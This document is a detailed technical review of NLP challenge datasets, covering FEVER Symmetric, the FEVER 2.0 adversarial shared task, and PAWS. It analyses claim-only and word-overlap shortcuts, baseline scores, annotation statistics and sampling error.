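Schuster and colleagues started with 239 original pairs, 99 labelled SUPPORTS and 140 labelled REFUTES. The full set is four times as large, with 956 pairs split evenly between the two labels. They left out NEI pairs because these are easy to produce. As a result, the set cannot be used to test whether a model recognises insufficient evidence.

They picked the 239 pairs at random from those that NSMN had classified correctly, because they wanted to measure how much worse models do on the new pairs rather than collect cases that were hard for NSMN. But a system that relies on cues is right most often when the cue points to the correct label, so the selection probably favours claims with such cues. In a crossed pair, those cues point to the wrong label. The set may therefore be harder for NSMN, and for models that rely on similar cues, than a random sample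 of FEVER would have been.

Two annotators checked 285 of the 956 pairs and were allowed to answer "not enough information" (NEI). They agreed with the intended label in 94% of cases and reported typos or small grammatical errors in 2%. Cohen's kappa, which measures agreement beyond chance, was 0.88. A careful reader would probably score about 94% on this set.

Some of the labels conflict with FEVER's own rules. As in the Shakira example, a sentence describing Tim Roth as an American actor should not refute the claim that he is English, but the pair is labeled REFUTES. In another published group, the original evidence, as printed, connects Stanley Williams to a street gang with roots in Los Angeles. The researchers treat this as support for a new claim that he moved from Cuba to California at 15, although the evidence mentions neither Cuba nor his age. A model that applied FEVER's rules strictly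 would answer NEI in both cases and be marked wrong.

### Which pairs the 2019 scores cover

The 50% result depends on complete groups, but Schuster and colleagues report accuracy on the "generated" pairs, which exclude the originals. Their repository gives the generated pairs identifiers ending in 2, 3 or 4, so each original has three new pairs. *Coarse-to-Fine Memory Matching for Joint Retrieval and Classification* (2020) lists 717 pairs for the same test, which is 956 minus the 239 originals.

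Without the originals, the set is no longer symmetric. The new claim in each group still appears with both labels, so a claim-only rule gets one of its two pairs right. The original claim now appears only once, with the opposite of its FEVER label. A claim-only rule gets this pair right only if it had the original wrong. If the rule is right on a share a of the originals, its score on the remaining pairs is

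(1 + (1 − a)) / 3 = (2 − a) / 3

A claim-only rule that gets every original pair right scores one third on the generated pairs, rather than one half. One that gets 79.1% of the originals right, which is RoBERTa's claim-only accuracy on two-label FEVER, would score 40.3%. Always answering SUPPORTS is right on 99 of the 239 originals and scores 52.9% on the generated pairs, while always answering REFUTES scores 47.1%.

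The table compares the 2019 results with these baselines. All the figures are for SUPPORTS and REFUTES pairs only.

| Model or rule | FEVER development data | Generated pairs | Drop in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best constant answer | about 50% | 52.9% | – |
| Claim-only rule, right on every original | – | 33.3% | – |
| ESIM | 80.8% | 55.9% | 24.9 |
| NSMN | 81.8% | 58.7% | 23.1 |
| BERT | 86.2% | 58.3% | 27.9 |

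These drops are large, and unfamiliar vocabulary does not explain them, because every word in the new sentences also occurs in FEVER. The scores suggest that the models still made some use of the evidence, since models that ignored it and did well on the originals would have scored well below 50%. Suppose that a model judged 37.5% of the new pairs correctly from the evidence and, for the rest, used a claim-only rule that gets every original pair right. That rule would be right on about a third of the remaining pairs, so the model's expected score would be 0.375 + 0.625/3, or 58.3%, the same as BERT's. Other mixtures of reading and guessing would give the same total.

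Leaving out the originals also makes the results look worse. NSMN got all 239 originals right, because only pairs it classified correctly were chosen. Adding them back would raise its score from 58.7% to 69.0% on the full 956 pairs, where a claim-only rule scores 50%.

*Learning from others' mistakes* (2020) reports one model that scored about what a claim-only rule would. The model, a small network called TinyBERT, scored 69.4% on FEVER's development data and 43.1% on the symmetric test. A claim-only rule that was right on 69.4% of the original examples would score 43.5% on the symmetric test, which suggests that TinyBERT made little use of the evidence.

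A lower score on FEVER Symmetric doesn't prove that a model relies on cues in the claim, because the model can also lose points by answering "not enough info" (NEI). The training data in Schuster and colleagues' repository includes NEI examples, so a model trained on it may have learned to give that answer when the claim and evidence fit together oddly. Unless the scoring rules out NEI, some of the errors may be NEI answers that have little to do with the cues.

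### Errors on altered evidence

*Coarse-to-Fine Memory Matching* breaks down the results of a BERT-based system that handles retrieval and classification together. The system scored 60.8% overall on the 717 pairs. It scored 81.6% when a new claim was paired with the original Wikipedia sentence, but only 50.4% when the evidence was new. Nearly all of the loss therefore came from pairs with altered evidence.

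Cues in the claims could produce this pattern. For example, the researchers changed "Aristotle spent time in Athens" to "Aristotle did not visit Athens". With the original evidence, the new claim is labeled REFUTES, the label that "did not" predicts in FEVER. With the new evidence, in which he misses the chance to join Plato's Academy, the claim is labeled SUPPORTS, so the cue predicts the wrong label.

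Parametric knowledge, the facts a model stored during training, could produce the same pattern. The new evidence has to contradict the original evidence, so if Wikipedia is right, the new evidence is false. For example, Aristotle did live in Athens and Telemundo is not an English-language network, contrary to the altered sentences. A model that ignored the evidence and answered from a perfect memory would get every pair with original evidence right and every pair with new evidence wrong. Its answers would depend only on the claim and would be right on every original pair, so it would score 33.3% on the generated pairs. The total score therefore cannot distinguish a model that relies on cue words such as "did not" from one that relies on remembered facts.

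The new sentences may also be unusual in themselves. *Coarse-to-Fine Memory Matching* points out that some of them change the type of subject, for example from a television show to a music album. Altering a sentence in isolation may also make it subtly unlike ordinary Wikipedia text. A model could then do badly because it had never seen evidence of this kind.

Schuster and colleagues attributed the drop to bias in the training data. When they reweighted the training examples to weaken phrase cues, BERT's score rose by 3.3 points, which suggests that these cues are at least part of the cause but is only a small part of the 27.9-point drop. Explicit negation is unlikely to account for most of the drop, because Konior and colleagues found it in only 7% of the claims they examined. Their count may have missed phrases such as "failed to", and other cues may be at work, so wording could matter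 more than these figures suggest. The safest conclusion is that the models often failed to follow the evidence when it conflicted with what they had learned, though it remains unclear how much of that was due to wording and how much to stored facts.

Including evidence that conflicts with a model's knowledge is useful because facts can change. Schuster and colleagues give the example "Halep failed to ever win a Wimbledon title", which was true until the tennis player Simona Halep won in July 2019. A model that learned the old fact should change its answer once her Wikipedia page changes. False evidence about Aristotle tests the same ability more artificially, because the facts about his time in Athens will not change. A human fact-checker might reasonably doubt the source of such evidence, but FEVER's labels depend only on the given text and don't account for that doubt.

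### Sampling error and the later version

A test of 717 pairs gives fairly imprecise scores. If the pairs are independent, BERT's accuracy of 58.3% has a standard error of √(0.583 × 0.417/717), or 1.8 percentage points, which gives a 95% interval from about 54.7% to 61.9%. The drop of 27.9 points is far larger than this margin of error, but the 0.4-point difference between NSMN and BERT is too small to show that either model is better. ESIM's 55.9% is not clearly better than the 52.9% for always answering SUPPORTS.

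The pairs are also not independent, because the three in each group share sentences. If a model always got all three right or all three wrong, the test would contain only 239 separate observations and the standard error would rise to 3.2 points. Grouping can also make the standard error smaller than the formula suggests, because a claim-only rule gets either one or two of the three right in every group, so its score varies less. Resampling whole groups would give the right standard error in either case, and *Where Do Fact-Checking Errors Arise* (2026) uses this method for Wikipedia claims that are variants of one another.

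Scores also vary between training runs. Schuster and colleagues later trained BERT five times from different random starting points and reported an average of 57.5% on the generated pairs, with a standard deviation of 1.6 points. Other groups reported similar averages: 57.9% in *Mind the Trade-off* (Utama, Moosavi and Gurevych, 2020), 56.5% in *End-to-End Bias Mitigation by Modelling Biases in Corpora* (Karimi Mahabadi, Belinkov and Henderson, 2019), and 55.1% in *Learning from others' mistakes*. An improvement of two or three points from a single training run could easily be due to chance.

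Schuster and colleagues then released version 0.2, which adds new cases and has separate development and test sets of 708 and 712 pairs. They intended the development set for choosing training settings. With the first version, this meant tuning on the test set itself. Some later work also trained models on the development set, including *ProoFVer* (2021), which writes out a proof for each verdict. Scores from such models are not comparable with those from models trained only on FEVER.

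Version 0.2 appears to consist of complete groups, since 708 and 712 are both divisible by four, and Thorne and Vlachos say each claim has one passage that supports it and one that refutes it. The claim-only baseline is then 50% again, but other scores should be higher because the originals are back. Utama and colleagues tested the same BERT models on both versions and got 57.9% on the first and 64.4% on the second. If BERT gets 85.8% of the originals right, its accuracy on FEVER's development data, adding them to the first version would raise its score from 57.9% to 64.9%. The originals could therefore explain the whole difference, even if the newer cases are no easier.

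Even on version 0.2, scores from different papers are hard to compare. Thorne and Vlachos report 74.8% for BERT and 78.3% for RoBERTa on the 712 test pairs. Their BERT score is about ten points higher than Utama and colleagues' BERT score. The two groups prepared their training data and trained their models differently, and these choices evidently affect scores as much as many of the improvements researchers have tried to measure with this test.

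Anyone who trains on part of the set also has to keep its groups together. Konior and colleagues used their 316 claims, without evidence, as a negative control, a test on which their method should find nothing. They measured AUC, the probability that a model ranks a random example of one label above a random example of the other, which is 0.5 for guessing. A simple classifier built on BERT's representations scored 0.425, worse than guessing. They traced this to claims that had a near-identical twin with the opposite label, such as one about the football championship of Africa and another about Asia. They had split the claims randomly into five parts, so four times in five the classifier was trained on one twin and tested on the other. It gave the second twin the label of the first. Its AUC was 0.357 on the 228 claims with a twin and 0.601 on the 88 without.

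The score of 0.601 also shows that a claim-only method can beat chance on some data taken from FEVER Symmetric. The 50% result holds only if every claim appears with both labels. Once each claim has a single label, wording and world knowledge can become useful again.

### FEVER 2.0

FEVER 2.0, a 2019 competition, took a broader approach than FEVER Symmetric, which supplies the evidence and targets one shortcut. The competition let people attack complete systems in any way they liked. Thorne, Vlachos and colleagues (2019), in *The Second Fact Extraction and VERification (FEVER2.0) Shared Task*, describe three phases. "Builders" submitted systems trained on FEVER, "breakers" wrote claims to make those systems fail, and "fixers" tried to repair the weaknesses. The breakers could try small batches of claims on eight systems before their final submissions, so they aimed their claims at the systems'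 failures, whereas FEVER Symmetric began with one system's successes.

The organisers started from the FEVER score, the percentage of claims for which a system gives the right label with the right evidence, and derived two measures from it. A breaker's potency is the average amount by which systems fall short of a perfect score on its claims:

potency(a) = c_a × average over all systems s of (1 − f(s, a))

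Here f(s, a) is the FEVER score of system s on the claims from breaker a, and c_a is the breaker's correctness rate, the proportion of those claims that are grammatical and correctly labelled. Without c_a, a breaker could score well by submitting wrong labels. The team TMLab had a potency of 66.8% and a correctness rate of 84.8%, which implies that systems averaged a FEVER score of only about 21% on its claims. A system's resilience is its average FEVER score across the breakers, with more weight given to breakers with higher correctness rates.

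| System | FEVER score, ordinary test | Resilience |
|---|---|---|
| Always NEI | 33.3% | about 33.3% |
| Papelo | 57.4% | 37.3% |
| UCLMR | 62.5% | 35.8% |
| DOMLIN | 68.5% | 35.8% |
| CUNLP | 67.1% | 32.9% |
| UNC (the NSMN system) | 64.2% | 30.5% |
| Athene | 61.6% | 25.4% |
| GPLSI | 58.1% | 19.6% |
| Original FEVER baseline | 27.5% | 11.1% |

The rules required breakers to submit equal numbers of claims for each of the three labels, so a system that always answered "Not Enough Info" would have a resilience of about a third. Only three of the eight systems did better. The most resilient, Papelo, had the second-lowest score on the ordinary test, so the usual ranking was a poor predictor of performance on adversarial claims.

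The results for each type of attack, averaged over the eight systems in the next table, show that much of this weakness had little to do with cues in the claim. The organisers do not report the mix of labels for each type, so the score a system would get by always giving the same answer is unknown. Several types also have very few claims.

| Attack | Claims | Label accuracy | FEVER score |
|---|---|---|---|
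| Combining facts from several pages | 130 | 51.6% | 31.5% |
| Rewriting dates, such as "4 years before 2005" | 94 | 34.2% | 27.5% |
| Comparing the sizes of geographic regions | 38 | 16.1% | 0% |
| Combining facts from several pages and reasoning about time | 24 | 24.5% | 8.3% |
| Paraphrasing in words borrowed from other texts | 9 | 43.1% | 0% |

The paraphrases defeated every system because none found the right evidence, though they often gave the right label. FEVER Symmetric cannot detect this search failure because it supplies the evidence. The other attacks required arithmetic or several steps of reasoning, which FEVER's training claims rarely do. *DeSePtion* (2020), by the team that wrote the claims combining several pages, reports a potency of 88% for those that were supported and 93% for those that were refuted. These figures imply average FEVER scores of about 12% and 7%, so NEI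 claims, which need no evidence, probably account for much of the 31.5% in the table.

The same team, CUNLP, made the only submission to the fixing phase. The submission improved the system's search across several pages and added rules for arithmetic with dates. Resilience rose from 32.9% to 36.6%, and the ordinary FEVER score rose from 67.1% to 68.8%. The team had written many of the attacks itself, so the gain may not carry over to weaknesses it had not anticipated.

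The attacks in FEVER 2.0 were so varied that a low score on it is weak evidence of claim-only bias, but the competition gave researchers a second source of difficult claims. *Get Your Vitamin C! Robust Fact Verification with Contrastive Evidence* (2021) used these claims alongside FEVER Symmetric to test models trained on new data, and *Where Do Fact-Checking Errors Arise* still included 93 of them in November 2026.

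## Why do models take shared words for shared meaning, and how does PAWS show it?

In QQP, two questions with the same words usually mean the same thing. A model that learns this as a rule will rarely be wrong on QQP's test data, but it will treat "flights from New York to Florida" and "flights from Florida to New York" as paraphrases.

### Where QQP's non-duplicates come from

Quora's first way of sampling question pairs produced many more duplicates than non-duplicates, so the company added non-duplicates. One source was pairs of "related questions", which deal with similar topics but ask different things. This account comes from Quora's own description of the data, quoted by Zhang, Bai and colleagues (2019) in *Selection Bias Explorations and Debias Methods for Natural Language Sentence Matching Datasets*. (Their lead author is not the Zhang who led the work on PAWS.)

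Very few related questions differ only in word order. Among QQP's roughly 400,000 pairs, Zhang and colleagues found only about 1,000 with identical bags of words. Of these, 80% were duplicates, compared with 37% of all QQP pairs. A typical duplicate is "Bangkok vs Shanghai?" and "Shanghai vs Bangkok?". The rule "same words, same meaning" is therefore usually right for such pairs.

The exceptions are too rare to have much effect on training. Tu, Lalwani and colleagues (2020), in *An Empirical Study on Robustness to Spurious Correlations using Pre-trained Language Models*, counted 247 non-duplicate pairs with identical bags of words in QQP, whose training set has about 364,000 pairs. A model could get all 247 wrong and lose less than 0.1 percentage points of training accuracy.

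Partial overlap is a weaker cue, but it applies to far more pairs. Yaghoobzadeh, Mehri and colleagues (2019), in *Increasing Robustness to Spurious Correlations using Forgettable Examples*, measured it with the Jaccard index, which is the number of distinct words two sentences share divided by the number of distinct words in both together. "What is software consulting?" and "What is Software consultant designation?" share three words out of six, so their index is 0.5. The average in QQP is 0.51 for duplicates and 0.34 for non-duplicates. The cue is therefore useful on average, but it can mislead on individual pairs such as the software questions, which are labelled not duplicate.

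Utama and colleagues measured how useful the shortcut is with a bias-only model, a model deliberately limited to the shortcut. Its only inputs were measures of how well the words of the two questions match, such as the percentage of shared words and the similarity of the words' embeddings. It labelled almost 80% of QQP's training pairs correctly, compared with about 63% for always answering "not duplicate". For 53% of the pairs, it gave the correct label a probability above 0.8. For MNLI, the figure was 12%, though high probabilities are harder to reach there because MNLI has three labels.

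Word order adds little to a model's score on QQP. Sinha, Jia and colleagues (2021), in *Masked Language Modeling and the Distributional Hypothesis*, trained a version of RoBERTa without position embeddings, which encode where each word is in the input. This version could use only the words themselves, yet it scored 87.8% on QQP, compared with 91.3% for the ordinary version. The 3.5-point difference may overstate the value of word order in QQP, because the model also lacked position embeddings during pretraining and probably learned less about language in general.

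In *Out of Order*, Pham, Bui and colleagues (2020) tested whether models that do receive word order use it. They took equal numbers of duplicate and non-duplicate QQP pairs that BERT and two similar models had labelled correctly, and shuffled the words of the first question in each pair. The models kept their answer for 83.2% of the pairs. Non-duplicates should keep their label after shuffling, so a model that answered "not duplicate" for every shuffled pair would keep its answer for 50% of them. Even if the models kept all their "not duplicate" answers, they still answered "duplicate" for about 66% of the original duplicates.

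But a shuffled question is not a fair test of understanding, because a person could often guess what the writer meant and might reasonably answer "duplicate". Pham and colleagues also swapped two nouns, which usually leaves a grammatical sentence, as in "How can smoking cancer give you lung marijuana?" The models kept 86.9% of their answers after these swaps. But some swaps don't change the meaning, and nobody had checked which ones did. PAWS solves both problems, because its swapped sentences are fluent and people have judged whether the meaning changed.

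### How often a question recurs

QQP also has a cue unrelated to word overlap. The same question can appear in many pairs, and Zhang, Bai and colleagues found that three counts based on these appearances predict a pair's label: how often the first question occurs in the dataset, how often the second occurs, and how many other questions are paired with both.

A classifier given only these counts, without the text of the questions, scored 79.6% on a test set where always giving the same answer scores 50%. With the third count alone, it scored 79.7%. A classifier based on 15 simple measures of the text, such as the difference in length and the percentage of shared words, scored 68.2%, and a recurrent neural network given the text of both questions scored 82.6%.

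Zhang, Bai and colleagues suspect that the cue came from the added non-duplicates. If the related questions were new to the dataset, they would occur in only one or a few pairs, while questions from Quora's original sample would recur. Pairs of two frequent questions tend to be duplicates, while pairs of a frequent and a rare question tend not to be.

A normal model sees one pair at a time, so it cannot count how often a question occurs in the dataset, but it could learn from the training data what frequent questions look like. To test this, Zhang, Bai and colleagues trained a recurrent network on QQP and then paired each of 517,970 training questions with itself. The correct answer is always "duplicate", and a rule based on shared words would get every pair right. The network got 89.5% right, and it gave lower scores to questions that occurred only once in the dataset. Rare questions may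 also be unusual in other ways, but the lower scores are consistent with the network having learned to use frequency as a cue.

The researchers then reweighted the test set to weaken the cue. With l standing for the three counts and y for the label, each pair received the weight

w = 1 / P(S = y | l)

where P(S = y | l) is the estimated probability that the dataset's makers were looking for a pair with label y, given those counts. Suppose that duplicates and non-duplicates are equally common overall, but that 80 of 100 pairs with certain counts are duplicates. Each duplicate then gets a weight of 1/0.8 = 1.25 and each non-duplicate a weight of 1/0.2 = 5. Both groups have a total weight of 100, so the counts no longer predict the label.

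On the reweighted test set, the accuracy of the classifier that used only the counts fell from 79.6% to 54.4%, where always giving the same answer scores 51.6%. The recurrent network fell from 84.0% to 78.8%, which suggests that about five points of its ordinary score came from the frequency cue. This estimate is rough because the weights ranged from 0.51 to 4,953, so a few heavily weighted pairs could have a large effect.

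High accuracy on QQP can therefore come from word overlap, frequency or understanding the questions. PAWS is designed to test only for reliance on word overlap.

### Swapping words without breaking the sentence

To build PAWS (Paraphrase Adversaries from Word Scrambling), researchers took sentences from QQP and Wikipedia and generated new ones with nearly the same words, either by swapping words or by translating the sentences into German and back.

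To swap words, a program first tags each word with its part of speech and marks the names of people, places and organisations. The tags form a template. For "Can a bad person become good?", the template has two slots for adjectives, and the program may fill them only with "bad" and "good". It can use each word only once, so the new sentence has the same bag of words as the original.

A long sentence allows many rearrangements, and most of them are nonsense. The program therefore fills the template from left to right and uses a language model to estimate how probable each partial sentence is. It keeps the 100 most probable versions at each step, a method called beam search. It then picks the most probable complete sentence that differs from the original, which in this example is "Can a good person become bad?"

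The program accepts the new sentence s′ only if it is nearly as natural as the original sentence s:

LM(s′) ≥ LM(s) − 3.0

LM is the logarithm of the probability that the language model assigns to a sentence. If this is the natural logarithm, the new sentence can be at most about 20 times (e³) less probable than the original. Only about 3% of the candidates passed these checks.

Zhang and colleagues also removed 99% of the pairs that differed only in the order of a list, such as "A and B" and "B and A". This made the data more varied but removed many swaps that leave the meaning unchanged, so PAWS is not a random sample of sentence pairs with the same words.

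Annotators then read each new sentence without seeing the original and accepted, corrected or rejected it. Most corrections were small, such as changing "a apple" to "an apple". For each remaining pair, annotators made five judgments about whether the two sentences were paraphrases. Zhang and colleagues kept pairs on which at least four of the five judgments agreed.

| Swapped pairs | From QQP | From Wikipedia |
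|---|---|---|
| Sent to annotators | 16,280 | 50,000 |
| Accepted unchanged | 10,699 | 39,903 |
| Corrected | 3,626 | 7,387 |
| Rejected | 1,955 | 2,710 |
| Judged paraphrases | 4,693 (33%) | 5,725 (12%) |
| Judged non-paraphrases | 9,632 (67%) | 41,565 (88%) |
| Kept, with at least four of five agreeing | 12,665 | 43,647 |

Swapping words reverses the pattern in QQP, where 80% of the pairs with the same words are duplicates. In one pair that failed the agreement test, the first question was why 20th-century music is so different from 21st-century music, and the second swapped the two centuries. Three annotators said the meanings differed and two said they did not.

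In the pairs that remained, individual judgments matched the majority 95.8% of the time for QQP and 97.5% for Wikipedia. Because a pair with a four-to-one vote still counts as 80% agreement, these figures imply that the annotators were unanimous on about 79% of the QQP pairs and 88% of the Wikipedia pairs.

### Translating into German and back

Swapping alone would have produced a Wikipedia set in which nearly 90% of the pairs were non-paraphrases. Zhang and colleagues therefore used back translation to produce paraphrases. They translated each English sentence into German, kept the five best translations, and translated each of these back into English in five ways, which gave up to 25 new versions of a sentence. They chose German because it changed the word order more than other languages did. They used this method only for Wikipedia because the translation systems handled Quora's questions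 badly.

The new version had to share most of its words with the original. The cosine similarity between the two sentences' word counts had to be at least 0.9, where 1 means the counts are identical and 0 means the sentences share no words. For example, one back translation changed "formed" to "founded" in a sentence of ten different words about a rock band. The other nine words stayed the same, so the similarity was 0.9, just enough to qualify.

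The researchers also wanted changes in word order, which they measured with the inversion rate. They matched each word in one sentence with the same word in the other, then calculated the share of pairs of matched words that had changed their relative order. Their example has six matched words, which form 6 × 5 / 2 = 15 pairs. Nine of these had changed order, so the inversion rate is 9/15, or 0.6.

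An invented example gives the same result. "The band played in Paris yesterday" becomes "In Paris yesterday the band played". The words "the", "band" and "played" all came before "in", "Paris" and "yesterday" and now come after them, which reverses 3 × 3 = 9 pairs of words. The other six pairs, such as "the" and "band", keep their order.

Zhang and colleagues selected back translations so that at least half had an inversion rate above 0.02. This threshold is so low that a single reversed pair of words in a short sentence would exceed it, so many back-translated pairs may differ mainly in a replaced word. Annotators judged 25,521 of the 26,897 back-translated pairs (94.9%) to be paraphrases.

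### Combining the two kinds of pairs

If the researchers had just mixed the two kinds of pairs, a model could have learned that pairs with a replaced word are nearly always paraphrases and that pairs with exactly the same words usually are not. They reduced this problem by combining the sentences.

Once annotators have compared an original sentence with its swapped version and with its back translation, their judgments often determine whether the swapped version and the back translation are paraphrases of each other.

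| Original and swapped version | Original and back translation | Label for swapped version and back translation |
|---|---|---|
| paraphrase | paraphrase | paraphrase |
| non-paraphrase | paraphrase | non-paraphrase |
| paraphrase | non-paraphrase | non-paraphrase |
| non-paraphrase | non-paraphrase | unknown, so left out |

The label of the last pair is unknown because two sentences that differ in meaning from a third may or may not mean the same thing. The researchers applied the same rules to back translations of swapped sentences.

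The second row supplies non-paraphrases with both a swap and a replaced word. One published pair appears to be an example: "Although interchangeable, the body pieces on the 2 cars are not similar" and "Although similar, the body parts are not interchangeable on the 2 cars." The adjectives are swapped, and "parts" replaces "pieces".

The complete dataset has 108,463 pairs with labels from annotators.

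| Part | Training | Development | Test | Paraphrases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PAWS-QQP | 11,988 | 677 | – | 31.3% |
| PAWS-Wiki | 49,401 | 8,000 | 8,000 | 44.2% |
| PAWS-Wiki, swapped pairs only | 30,397 | – | – | 9.6% |

The swapped-only pairs are those that had no back translation available. Zhang and colleagues also released about 656,000 Wikipedia pairs that they labeled automatically, assuming that every swap changes the meaning and every back translation preserves it.

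### What a constant answer scores on PAWS-QQP

Paraphrases make up 31.3% of the PAWS-QQP training and development pairs combined, so always answering "no" would score 68.7% on the whole set. But the published scores come from only the 677 development pairs, which seem to contain a smaller share of paraphrases.

This can be worked out from two other sources. Utama and colleagues trained BERT on QQP and found that it got 96.9% of the paraphrases in PAWS right and 9.8% of the non-paraphrases. Yaghoobzadeh and colleagues give that model's overall accuracy on the 677 pairs as 34.3%. If p is the share of paraphrases, then

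0.969p + 0.098(1 − p) = 0.343

and p is about 0.28. The figures for another of Utama and colleagues' models, 91.0%, 19.8% and 39.8%, give the same result. On the development pairs, always answering "yes" would therefore score about 28%, and always answering "no" about 72%.

On QQP, the baseline here is 50% rather than 63%, because the test set in these experiments has equal numbers of both labels.

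### Scores before and after training on PAWS

Zhang and colleagues tested six models that differ in their ability to represent a word in the context of the whole sentence and to compare individual words across the two sentences.

- The BOW model has neither ability. It counts single words and pairs of neighbouring words, and answers "yes" if the two sentences' encodings are similar enough.
- The BiLSTM and ESIM use context, but in this version they compare only the finished encodings of the two sentences.
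- DecAtt (Decomposable Attention Model) compares the words of the two sentences with each other but ignores their order.
- DIIN (Densely Interactive Inference Network) and BERT have both abilities.

The table gives accuracy and, in brackets, the area under the precision-recall curve (AUC-PR). AUC-PR measures how well a model ranks paraphrases above non-paraphrases, and doesn't depend on the threshold chosen to separate "yes" from "no". A perfect ranking scores 100%, and a random one scores about the share of paraphrases in the data, which is 28% here.

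| Model | QQP, trained on QQP | PAWS-QQP, trained on QQP | PAWS-QQP, trained on QQP and PAWS-QQP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always "yes" | 50% | about 28% | about 28% |
| Always "no" | 50% | about 72% | about 72% |
| BOW | 83.2% | 29.0% (27.1%) | 30.0% (27.3%) |
| BiLSTM | 86.3% | 34.8% (37.9%) | 57.6% (52.3%) |
| ESIM | 85.3% | 38.9% (26.9%) | 66.5% (48.1%) |
| DecAtt | 87.8% | 33.3% (26.3%) | 67.4% (51.1%) |
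| DIIN | 89.2% | 32.8% (32.4%) | 83.8% (77.8%) |
| BERT | 90.5% | 33.5% (35.1%) | 85.0% (83.1%) |

After training on QQP alone, every model scored below 40% on PAWS-QQP, close to what a model would score by always answering "yes". Utama and colleagues' figures show that BERT did answer "yes" to about 92% of all pairs, accepting 96.9% of the paraphrases and 90.2% of the non-paraphrases.

*Towards Debiasing NLU Models from Unknown Biases* (Utama, Moosavi and Gurevych, 2020) reports that BERT's F1 score for non-duplicates was 92.9 on QQP but 17.6 on PAWS. F1 combines a model's misses and false alarms for one label. A model that labelled every pair a duplicate would score 0 for non-duplicates.

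Small differences between these low accuracies are weak evidence of which model is better. ESIM has the highest accuracy in the middle column, but its AUC-PR is no better than a random ranking's. It answered "no" more often than the others, and because most of the pairs are non-paraphrases, extra "no" answers raise accuracy even if they are given at random. This effect may also explain an odd result from Tu and colleagues. A BERT network without the usual pretraining scored 40.6% on PAWS-QQP, compared with 36.1% for normal BERT, although it did nearly eight points worse on QQP.

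Zhang and colleagues then added the 11,988 PAWS-QQP training pairs to the QQP training set. BERT's accuracy rose to 85.0% and DIIN's to 83.8%, both well above the 72% that always answering "no" would score. With only 677 test pairs, the standard error of these scores is about 1.4 points, so the gap between the models could be due to chance. DIIN has about 590,000 parameters and BERT has over 100 million, so the task does not seem to require a very large network.

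The accuracy of ESIM and DecAtt also rises, by 27.7 and 34.1 points, but it remains below that of a program that always answers "no", whether that baseline is 72% or the 69% for the whole set. Most of the gain could come from answering "no" more often. The models did learn something, since their AUC-PR rose to 48.1% and 51.1%, well above the 28% for a random ranking. Accuracy alone would be misleading, because the gain over their earlier scores exaggerates what they learned and the comparison with always answering "no" hides it.

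The bag-of-words model (BOW) learned almost nothing. The two sentences in a swapped pair contain each word the same number of times, so the model can distinguish them only by their pairs of neighbouring words, which reveal little about who did what to whom.

Google's data announcement, *Releasing PAWS and PAWS-X* (2019), attributed the original failures to a lack of training pairs that share most of their words but differ in meaning. Without such pairs, even models able to represent the pattern have difficulty learning it. The results support this explanation for BERT and DIIN, which did well once they had examples, but BOW is limited by the model itself.

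Adding the PAWS pairs left BERT's accuracy on QQP at 90.5%, which is useful in practice but does not show that BERT had stopped relying on overlap. A model could keep the overlap rule for most pairs and learn one exception, labeling a pair as not a paraphrase whenever the words were the same but in a different order. It would score about 72% on PAWS-QQP, and its QQP accuracy would hardly change, because only about 1,000 of QQP's 400,000 pairs have identical bags of words. BERT's 85.0% on PAWS-QQP shows that it learned more than this exception.

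Pairs of identical sentences are a more extreme form of this exception. They arose when annotators corrected a swapped sentence back into its original form. Zhang and colleagues removed these pairs from the development and test sets but kept them in the training data, where they made up about 8% of the pairs, because a model trained without them gave identical sentences low similarity scores.

### How many pairs a model needs

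The improvement requires thousands of examples. As Zhang and colleagues added PAWS-QQP pairs to the QQP training data, the AUC-PR of both BERT and DIIN rose from about 30% with no PAWS pairs to 74% with 6,000, and was still rising when they reached all 11,988.

Utama and colleagues split PAWS-QQP differently, with 2,500 pairs for training and about 10,000 for testing. As they added training pairs, BERT improved on non-duplicates but slowly got worse on duplicates. With all 2,500, its overall accuracy was 71.6%, barely better than the roughly 69% it would get on this larger test set by always answering "no". Much of its early improvement seems to have come from changing its usual answer from "yes" to "no".

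PAWS is also harder to learn than some other challenge sets. When Tu and colleagues trained models directly on HANS, accuracy quickly reached 100%, but with a similar number of PAWS-QQP pairs it rose slowly to around 90%. HANS uses a few templates, whereas PAWS has longer and more varied sentences.

Zhang and colleagues also tested whether training on one source helps with the other. The table gives DIIN's AUC-PR, with the approximate score of a random ranking in the first row for comparison.

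| Training data | QQP | PAWS-QQP | PAWS-Wiki |
|---|---|---|---|
| None, random ranking | 50% | 28% | 44% |
| QQP | 95.2% | 32.4% | 46.0% |
| QQP and PAWS-QQP | 95.3% | 77.8% | 70.5% |
| QQP and PAWS-Wiki | 95.3% | 58.5% | 92.9% |
| QQP, PAWS-Wiki and swapped-only pairs | 95.3% | 70.6% | 93.5% |
| QQP and both PAWS sets | 95.1% | 87.0% | 93.4% |
| All of the above | 95.3% | 89.9% | 93.8% |

DIIN could use what it learned from one source on the other, so it had learned more than the peculiarities of Quora's questions or Wikipedia's sentences. But the transfer was incomplete in both directions. For example, the 49,401 PAWS-Wiki pairs helped less on PAWS-QQP than the 11,988 pairs from PAWS-QQP itself. Both sets also come from the same swapping program, so this experiment cannot show how well the models would handle pairs of sentences that people wrote using the same words.

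### Does PAWS have a cue of its own?

In the Wikipedia part of PAWS, swapped pairs are mostly non-paraphrases and back-translated pairs are mostly paraphrases. A model that recognises how a pair was made could therefore predict its label without comparing meanings.

The combined pairs prevent models from identifying a paraphrase just by spotting a replaced word. If that were enough, models that ignore word order would do well on PAWS-Wiki, but they score close to what always answering "no" would, so the words alone are almost no help in predicting the label. BOW scored 55.8%, the same as always answering "no", and its AUC-PR of 41.1% was slightly below the 44% for a random ranking. DecAtt scored 57.1%. Sinha and colleagues got 57.2% from the RoBERTa model without position embeddings, while the ordinary version scored over 94%.

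But swapping is still linked to the label in the combined pairs. According to Zhang and colleagues, the final set includes all the back-translated pairs, of which 25,521 are paraphrases and 1,376 are not. PAWS-Wiki has 65,401 pairs in total, and 44.2% of them, or about 28,900, are paraphrases. In the remaining 38,500 or so pairs, the two sentences differ by a swap, and only about 3,400 of these pairs, or 9%, are paraphrases.

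A program that answered "no" whenever two words of the same type had changed places, and "yes" otherwise, would then be right on about 60,600 pairs (25,500 + 35,100), or 93% of the set. BERT scored 90.4%. The 93% figure is an estimate, because the published counts do not show exactly how many pairs of each kind ended up in the final set. Even so, a score in the low nineties on PAWS-Wiki does not prove that a model can tell a swap that changes the meaning from one that doesn't.

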